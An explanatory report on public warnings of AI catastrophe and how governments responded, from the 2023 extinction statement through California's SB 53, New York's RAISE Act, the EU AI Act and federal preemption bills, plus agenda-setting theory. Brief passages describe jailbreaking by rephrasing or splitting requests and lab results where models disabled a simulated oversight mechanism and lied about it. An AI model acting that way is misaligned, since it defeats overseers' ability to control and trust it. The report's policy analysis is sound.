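# Warnings of AI catastrophe and how governments respond

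## What the warnings say and what governments can do about them

Warnings of AI catastrophe are public claims that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to mass death, very large economic damage or a permanent loss of human control. "Catastrophic risk" means the chance of any of those outcomes. The warnings come from academic computer scientists, campaigners and politicians, and also from founders and employees of the companies that build the technology, which is unusual for an industry. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have since paid for research, collected promises, written a few laws and, in June 2026, forced the American company Anthropic to take two new models offline.

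Most of the warnings concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude models and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Developers give these models safeguards meant to prevent harm, such as training a model to refuse to explain how to build a weapon or filtering its answers. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks can be narrow, unlocking one behaviour, or universal, unlocking a whole class of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that jailbreaking had become harder but that users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

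Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can strip out its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

"Frontier" is hard to define in law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of September 2025 uses computing power, defining a frontier model as one whose training, including later adjustments, took more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Computing power is becoming a weaker proxy for ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the first stage of training used to account for 90–99% of the computing and tracked ability fairly well, but developers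 now get much of their improvement from other methods. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that its leading models had mostly used no more than 10^26 operations. Another user replied that the statement covered most of the company's 2026 models, so the largest could have used more. Even so, a model can advance the frontier and fall outside California's definition of it. The statute requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year from 2027.

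President Trump took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A model with dangerous knowledge of virology but no hacking ability would not qualify.

### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

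The most concrete warnings are about misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm. The evidence is already substantial for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also report that criminal groups and attackers with links to states use general-purpose AI in their operations. The same skill helps defenders find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads their assessment, went further in an interview with Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*), arguing that efforts to reduce the risk were lagging behind the models' usefulness to hackers.

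The warning about biological weapons is that a model could supply knowledge a would-be attacker lacks, such as details about pathogens or expert laboratory instructions. The attacker would still need materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of an obstacle those remain. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. These precautions do not show that anyone had come close to building one.

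Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It can happen without a malicious user. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for it. The system must have abilities that let it undermine control, such as long-range planning and evading oversight, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Laboratory work bears on the first two conditions. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The instruction accounts for much of this behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues concluded, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the abilities for a real loss of control. They also noted that models increasingly recognise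 when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety.

A faster version of this scenario involves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one until people can no longer follow the process. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are so uncertain about alignment, the tendency of a system to act as people intend.

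Extinction is an outcome of such failures, not a separate kind of failure. Most people who warn of it are worried about loss of control, though a weapon built with AI help could in principle cause it too. Lawmakers can address catastrophe without taking a view on extinction. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The harm Paul Christiano warned of is many orders of magnitude larger. Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that "most people could die" if developers built superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, without better alignment.

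There is less evidence for the more severe outcomes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that both evidence and severity vary by risk, even as the overall pressure rises. Incident records document harm from hacking, while the case for permanent loss of control rests on theory, modelling and controlled experiments, because a decisive observation would come too late to be useful.

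### Who gives the warnings

Researchers often express their worry as "p(doom)", a guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the probability at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Those last two figures are not comparable, because Amodei's has no deadline or defined outcome.

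Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has given different estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the campaigners behind If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes a personal estimate from 2024 of more than 50%, while Axios reports a more recent one of 10–20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and it seems right to read all of them that way. That includes the estimate in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), which is given to two decimal places, although Robins had arrived at 3.38% a year earlier.

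"Doomer" is a label, often hostile, for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely. Some people accept it: Robins describes a debate with Liron Shapira, who calls himself a doomer and puts the chance at roughly 50%. But a listener learns little from the label about which policies the person supports. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Amodei, who runs a company that is trying to build very powerful AI, asks for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies with the kind of access employees have, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A government would still have to choose between these very different policies whether it dismissed both men as doomers or deferred to both as experts.

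Many of the people giving these warnings also have a commercial interest in them. Warnings from a company's staff can promote its products as powerful, and any resulting rules can burden its rivals. Scientists with no product to sell have given similar warnings for years, so commercial interest cannot explain all of them, but it is a good reason to ask what evidence supports each one.

### The tools a government has

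A government that takes some part of this seriously can choose among eight main tools.

- Funding research means paying for better tests, better safeguards or better defences against attack.
- Voluntary commitments are promises that companies make and no court can enforce.
- Pre-release testing lets government or outside evaluators examine a model before the public can use it.
- Reporting duties oblige companies to disclose their safety plans, test results or accidents.
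- Licensing requires a company to get official permission before it trains or releases a model.
- Export controls limit who may give a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, including those living in the United States.
- Emergency orders tell a company to stop or change something at once.
- Bans forbid a type of system or activity outright.

Government funding for research can be small compared with private investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute offered £4 million in grants, of up to £200,000 each, for work on protecting society's systems, while private investment in generative AI ran to tens of billions of dollars a year.

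In practice the tools overlap. Pre-release testing can be compulsory or voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409 it is voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* shows that the directive that took Anthropic's models offline the same month was formally an export control but worked as an emergency order. How firmly voluntary commitments bind companies can depend on whether officials monitor them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House's accord with AI companies let them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The United States still had no mandatory national framework in September 2026, when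 Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* surveyed the options.

Across the list, this report distinguishes safety regulations from reactive measures. A safety regulation is a standing rule, set before the case it applies to, that aims to lower a stated risk across all comparable systems. A reactive measure is an action that officials take after a particular event and base more on that event than on any prior standard. SB 53 is a safety regulation. Developers above its computing threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The regulation is modest because each large company writes its own thresholds for dangerous capability, and the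 statute sets no general level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

### Five tests for a government's response

This report uses five tests to help judge whether a measure was any good, because calling it "regulation" or "reaction" does not settle that. The tests are the report's own and have no legal standing.

1. The standard existed before the case, so that the company could have read it and prepared.
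2. Reasons and evidence are on record, where somebody outside the decision can check them. For secret material that might be a judge reading in private.
3. The measure covers all comparable systems. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes how experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had or would soon have the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic and the administration to restrict one model, Claude Mythos.
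4. It lowers the risk that the warning was about. A limit on hacking does nothing about biological weapons unless someone can show the connection.
5. Those it affects can contest it, and it outlasts the news.

A product recall shows how these tests work. Suppose a country's safety law sets a maximum surface temperature for portable heaters and lets a regulator recall any heater that exceeds it. After a house burns down, the regulator tests the heater, finds that it runs too hot, publishes the measurements, recalls it and checks other brands that use the same part. The manufacturer can appeal, and the limit stays in force. The fire prompted the recall, but the recall is not a reactive measure in the sense above, because an existing standard determined what the regulator looked for and what followed. The recall easily passes four of the five tests. Whether it passes the fourth depends on how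 the fires start. If they start in the wiring, a recall based on surface temperature would do little to prevent them, even though it is lawful, fair and consistent.

Without the law, a minister might respond to the same fire by phoning the manufacturer and ordering it to stop selling that heater, giving no measurements and leaving other brands alone. The minister may be right about the heater, and the order may save lives. But outsiders can't tell whether the minister is right, and the manufacturer of the next dangerous heater doesn't learn what to change.

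The tests can slow a government down, and defenders of emergency action have a serious argument for putting speed first. AI abilities grow quickly while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly, so a government may lock in a useless rule by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If attackers can already use a model, people remain exposed while officials draft a standard, and for an open-weight model the exposure is permanent from the first download. On this view, a prior standard, a full public record and a right of appeal are appropriate only for slower hazards, and acting against one system is better than acting against none. The fourth test is harder to give up for speed, because acting quickly doesn't help if the measure fails to reduce the danger.

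Legislators can ease the conflict by writing emergency powers into law in advance. The heater law could let the regulator halt sales for ten days on preliminary evidence, with a hearing within that time. This works for dangers that someone foresaw well enough to describe in a statute, but even the developers of frontier models are often unsure which abilities the next model will have.

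## How early warnings became institutes, orders and laws, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a campaigning non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. They asked every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

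The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised in May. The statement proposed no policies, so a minister who agreed with it had to look elsewhere for them. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and European rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

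Neither a pause nor licensing became law in the United States or the European Union. China came closer by requiring companies, since August 2023, to register public-facing generative AI services that could sway public opinion and to pass a security assessment before releasing them. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese rules of this kind mainly target content and ordinary security problems, and that catastrophe was added only recently, in non-binding documents.

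### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to cooperate but imposed no limits on anyone. Britain also used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, a government body whose technical staff test frontier models, and the United States announced a similar institute in the Department of Commerce. Both institutes relied on developers to give them access to models, and neither could stop a release.

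At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set for themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty have not kept the promise to publish.

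After that, governments chose names without the word "safety". France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS treats the new names as a sign that safety had become a lower priority. That is probably right about the politics, but testing continued, and by mid-2026 CAISI had agreements to examine models from five big American developers before release.

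### What Biden's order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Much of it concerned issues such as discrimination, privacy and jobs. Its main provision on catastrophic risk was a reporting duty based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Any company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, its protections against theft of the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well.

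Biden also told agencies to write guidelines for testing models and to make safety screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research funding. A company that reported alarming test results could still release the model, because he did not require anyone to get permission.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The Department of Commerce had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had never put it into force. Agencies had already finished many of the order's other instructions, which were one-off tasks, so revoking it had little effect on those. CSIS finds that the order's threshold of 10^26 operations is still the reference point for most American state bills, and that European negotiators, who were drafting their own rules for powerful models at about the same time as the order, used it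 as a benchmark.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Any president can revoke an executive order. State legislators in California had by then already tried to pass a more durable law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed that statement, opposed the bill and argued that regulation should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

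Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) described as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, differs greatly from the vetoed bill.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A duty to take reasonable care against critical harm, and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | No general duty of care. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or breaking the company's own framework |
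| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
| Audits | An independent audit every year | No audit. The largest developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | Written and published, with redactions | Written and published, with redactions, and reviewed every year |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury |
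| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, including contractors and subcontractors | Protection for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents |

The penalties in SB 53 are much smaller than those in SB 1047. SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing, so a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million or more. SB 53's $1 million penalty applies to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so it is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. A company might reasonably regard that as a cost of doing business, although a lawsuit from the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

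Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty, which was never true of the Seoul commitments. But the developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could drop a promise that has become inconvenient. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its policy a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem by stopping alone.

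The incident rules also have gaps. A developer must report the theft of a model's parameters, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or injury. However, even before any harm occurs, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This requirement comes directly from the warnings about loss of control.

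SB 53 asks less of companies than SB 1047 did, but it describes the danger more fully. According to CSIS, it was the first of the American bills to list loss of control among its risks. Legislators also lowered the number of casualties that makes a risk catastrophic, from 100 in earlier versions to 50.

The main pressure for the cuts came from industry. CSIS calls the shutdown clause one of the most controversial provisions of SB 1047, and no later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has included one. Legislators added an audit clause, with an outside evaluator, to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, even though an expert report that Newsom had commissioned after his veto had described third-party testing favorably. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project pushed for SB 53, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists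 these three advocacy groups as the bill's source. They got published frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, but not the audits.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was weakened even more before it became law. According to CSIS, early versions would have required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and forbidden developers to deploy models whose risk was too high. The final text included none of these provisions, and the evaluation requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to the wording of SB 53. It is stricter than SB 53 in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and in setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

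Companies won the argument against compulsory independent audits in the two states that acted first, but Illinois legislators kept the audits in their bill, SB 315, in 2026.

The European Union started work on its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and in 2023 its negotiators hurried to add duties for providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The act became law in 2024. Under its timetable, these duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers for violations in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not the duties on providers of general-purpose models.

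Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing "systemic risk", and the same duties then apply. Epoch AI estimates, in figures cited by CSIS, that only three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026 and that around fifteen more lay between the two thresholds.

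The four duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act. It gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also requires outside evaluation, except where a model resembles one already considered safe or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. Industry representatives complained that this went further than the act, and Meta declined to sign.

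### The fight to override state law

The state laws may not last in their present form. Since at least the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress have wanted federal law to displace state law on AI, which is called preemption. They first tried a clause in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that they cut it to five years as a compromise, and that the Senate then voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

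On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

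An order of this kind can pressure a state but cannot repeal its laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has said so at every stage, and Zhang and colleagues agree that displacing these laws generally takes an act of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission tried a more ambitious argument in July 2026, seeking comment on a policy statement under which existing federal law would already override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict.

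Pressure alone can still lead a state to weaken its law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's objection that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's leaders had been uneasy about the original act for some time, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

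The debate in Congress has moved from whether states may regulate AI to what the federal government would offer in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The draft would set national duties instead. The *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office said it would "elevate" the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to nationwide standards. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework anyone had yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was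 so sweeping.

The two representatives and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting, the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, large developers would undergo a compliance audit every year. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge continuously whether their precautions were adequate. State laws on how people use AI and laws protecting minors would remain in force.

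The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a frontier model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other route. No similar law was in force in June 2026, when the government acted against Anthropic.

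None of the federal proposals has become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by September 2026, but none had reached the floor. At the end of November, Congress had still not passed a statute overriding state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan now wants what she calls "floor preemption", in which federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would stand. Someone would then have to decide which state laws are stricter. That could be hard for a law like the RAISE Act, which has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than the federal proposals' sponsors first suggested but doesn't require an audit.

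### Backlash or new baseline

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of what she calls "AI panic", offers one explanation for why so much of what the warners asked for disappeared. In *2024*, an essay published in Techdirt at the end of that year, she describes a pattern in which "doomers" frighten people, use the fear to win support for strict rules, and leave the politicians who listened to regret it. Her two examples are the EU AI Act and SB 1047.

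She has a strong case about some of the proposals. The Center for AI Safety once wanted to ban open models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had already exceeded. Another group wanted to prohibit anything more capable than GPT-3, a model from 2020. Developers went far past those limits without the disasters that the proposals were meant to prevent. This gave legislators good reason to distrust the next limit campaigners proposed, though it does not show that much stronger models are safe. Some of the regret is also real. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the EU AI Act, said that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high".

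Her account of California is less convincing. Weiss-Blatt presents SB 1047 as an attempt to copy Europe, but CSIS found that the bill went much further than the EU act's rules for the same kind of model, and that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have thought it too burdensome. One of the two people who wrote the CSIS comparison advises a political group in the European Parliament, and may be inclined to see the European rules as moderate. Newsom's veto message also fits poorly with her account. He objected that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection suggests he did not think the warnings were hysterical.

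Trump's revocation of Biden's order is better evidence for a backlash, but the order stood for more than alarm about extinction. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal it because, they said, it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Companies in most industries resist audits and liability whether or not anyone has warned of catastrophe, so the loss of those clauses is weak evidence of a backlash against alarm in particular.

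The competing interpretation is that the warnings made disclosure look like the reasonable minimum. Events after Weiss-Blatt's essay support this. California's governor, who had vetoed an earlier safety bill, signed SB 53 and, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, called it a blueprint for other states. New York followed within three months. By July 2026, Republican members of Congress were sponsoring a bill that required audits, a provision California had been unable to keep in SB 53 a year earlier.

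But the companies may have shaped this baseline as much as the people warning about them did. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, and that the law was needed because not all of them were reporting consistently. CSIS describes the process as "coevolution", with the same handful of companies, academics and advocacy groups shaping the rules in several places at once. Warnings probably had some influence on the companies' decision to write frameworks, but by the time legislators considered requiring disclosure, the largest developers were mostly doing it already. A baseline can also weaken stricter proposals. After SB 53 passed, the tougher clauses in the New York and Massachusetts bills were quickly dropped to match it, which CSIS calls a "lock-in effect".

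The newest federal bills are a poor test of either reading because they came after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April 2026. Bullock dates the shift in Washington to that announcement, which moved the Trump administration in a way that three years of warnings had not.

The evidence best fits a modest version of the baseline reading. The warnings helped make catastrophic risk a legal category and disclosure a normal duty, but they did not persuade any American legislature to give officials standing power to hold back a dangerous model. Backlash explains part of that failure, mostly at the federal level, and ordinary lobbying explains at least as much.

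### Did the warnings speed up the race?

A harsher criticism is that the warnings helped create the danger. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for the magazine Palladium, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that the warners inspired ambitious people to build superintelligence by saying it was achievable and supremely powerful.

Landau-Taylor cites the histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI doom, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, citing concerns about alignment. Landau-Taylor also says he raised the problem with two leaders of the movement in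 2013. By his account, both accepted that publicity might accelerate the research, but neither gave an argument that the benefits would outweigh the risks.

Landau-Taylor makes a good case that the warnings influenced who founded the leading companies and why, but a much weaker one about how fast AI would have advanced without them. Google and other large firms had commercial reasons to invest in machine learning, and Landau-Taylor doesn't estimate what they would have built, or when, if nobody had written about extinction. The founding stories are consistent with the charge that the warnings brought the technology forward by years, but also with the very different charge that they mainly changed who ended up in control of it.

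In January 2025 he also predicted that if campaigners convinced the American government that AI was too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government would pursue the research itself, for military purposes, rather than regulate the technology to a halt. The Trump administration made winning the AI race with China its central aim that year, but it was dismissing the warnings at the time, so they can hardly have been the cause. When officials began to take the danger more seriously in 2026, they first arranged voluntary tests and then restricted two models, but they left the research with private companies.

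## Why events move governments more than warnings do

The shift in Washington after the Mythos announcement follows a pattern that political scientists have studied for decades. On issues such as oil spills, drug safety and public health, governments also ignored known dangers for years and then acted suddenly.

### Three streams and a short window

The most widely used explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon argued that noticing a problem, getting options from civil servants and choosing among them happen separately and in any order, and he described them as three streams.

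The problem stream contains the troubles competing for officials' attention, such as a worsening statistic, a program that a review has found to be failing, or a disaster. The policy stream contains proposals, which researchers, congressional staff and interest groups pass around and revise until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to colleagues. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised interests and who holds office.

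Major change becomes possible in a "policy window", a brief period when people are worried about a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and those in power have a reason to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that most windows close before anyone uses them. Proposals take much longer to develop than attention lasts, so advocates have to prepare them early and, in Kingdon's words, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who put time and resources into connecting a favoured proposal to a problem.

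Officials may also need to know that a solution exists before they give a problem sustained attention. This could help explain why politicians found it easy to set aside the 2023 extinction statement, which proposed no remedy.

The theory is loose, however. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge complaints that researchers define and measure the theory's terms inconsistently. After a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood in the record.

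### Focusing events

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem, a symbol that catches on, or a politician's personal experience. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition that co-author Thomas Birkland developed in 1997. Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time, which gives officials and companies little opportunity to play it down first.

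Birkland calls such occurrences "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much effect they will have. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings in the United States also get enormous attention but seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that each side of a bitterly contested issue fills the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda. They also cite research finding that an isolated event usually isn't enough, and that opportunities for policy change tend to arise as experience of a problem accumulates.

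Birkland has since become more cautious about his theory. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper presented as work in progress, he calls his earlier view that disasters teach people about the "real" problem "at best incomplete". A large event becomes a symbol, and participants in the debate give it whatever meaning suits their goals. He now argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create policies by themselves.

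### Why attention snowballs

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a frightening event can come to dominate public debate. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which is called the availability heuristic. After a vivid accident, people talk about the danger, which makes it easier to recall. It then seems more likely, so they talk about it more.

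Two social pressures strengthen the process. People who know little about a risk reasonably take their beliefs from others who seem to know more. Others hide their doubts, or pretend to agree, because they want approval. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, and those who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs". These people may work for companies, governments, the media or campaign groups. Kuran and Sunstein cite the toxic-waste scare at Love Canal, in New York State, as an example of a cascade that led to costly mistakes, but they also credit such campaigns with starting overdue debates about neglected problems.

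Nirit Weiss-Blatt's complaint about "AI panic" amounts to a claim that a harmful cascade took place. She could be partly right. If many signatories of the extinction statement relied on one another's judgement, the number of signatures overstates the independent evidence. But the same pressures can spread reassurance. An official whose colleagues laugh at "doomers" has a good reason to keep any worries to himself. A belief can spread through a cascade whether or not it is correct.

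After something goes wrong, officials also face pressure to be seen to act. Dutch researchers and civil servants call the result the "risk regulation reflex". Van Tol (2012), in *Opening Editorial to the Special Issue on the Risk Regulation Reflex*, uses the term for both a trend towards ever more far-reaching safety measures, whose costs may outweigh their benefits, and a hasty, disproportionate response to an incident. He also reports research by Michel van Eeten and Frederic Bouder, who found that politicians tend to assume citizens will accept no risk, whereas citizens weigh safety against other moral considerations.

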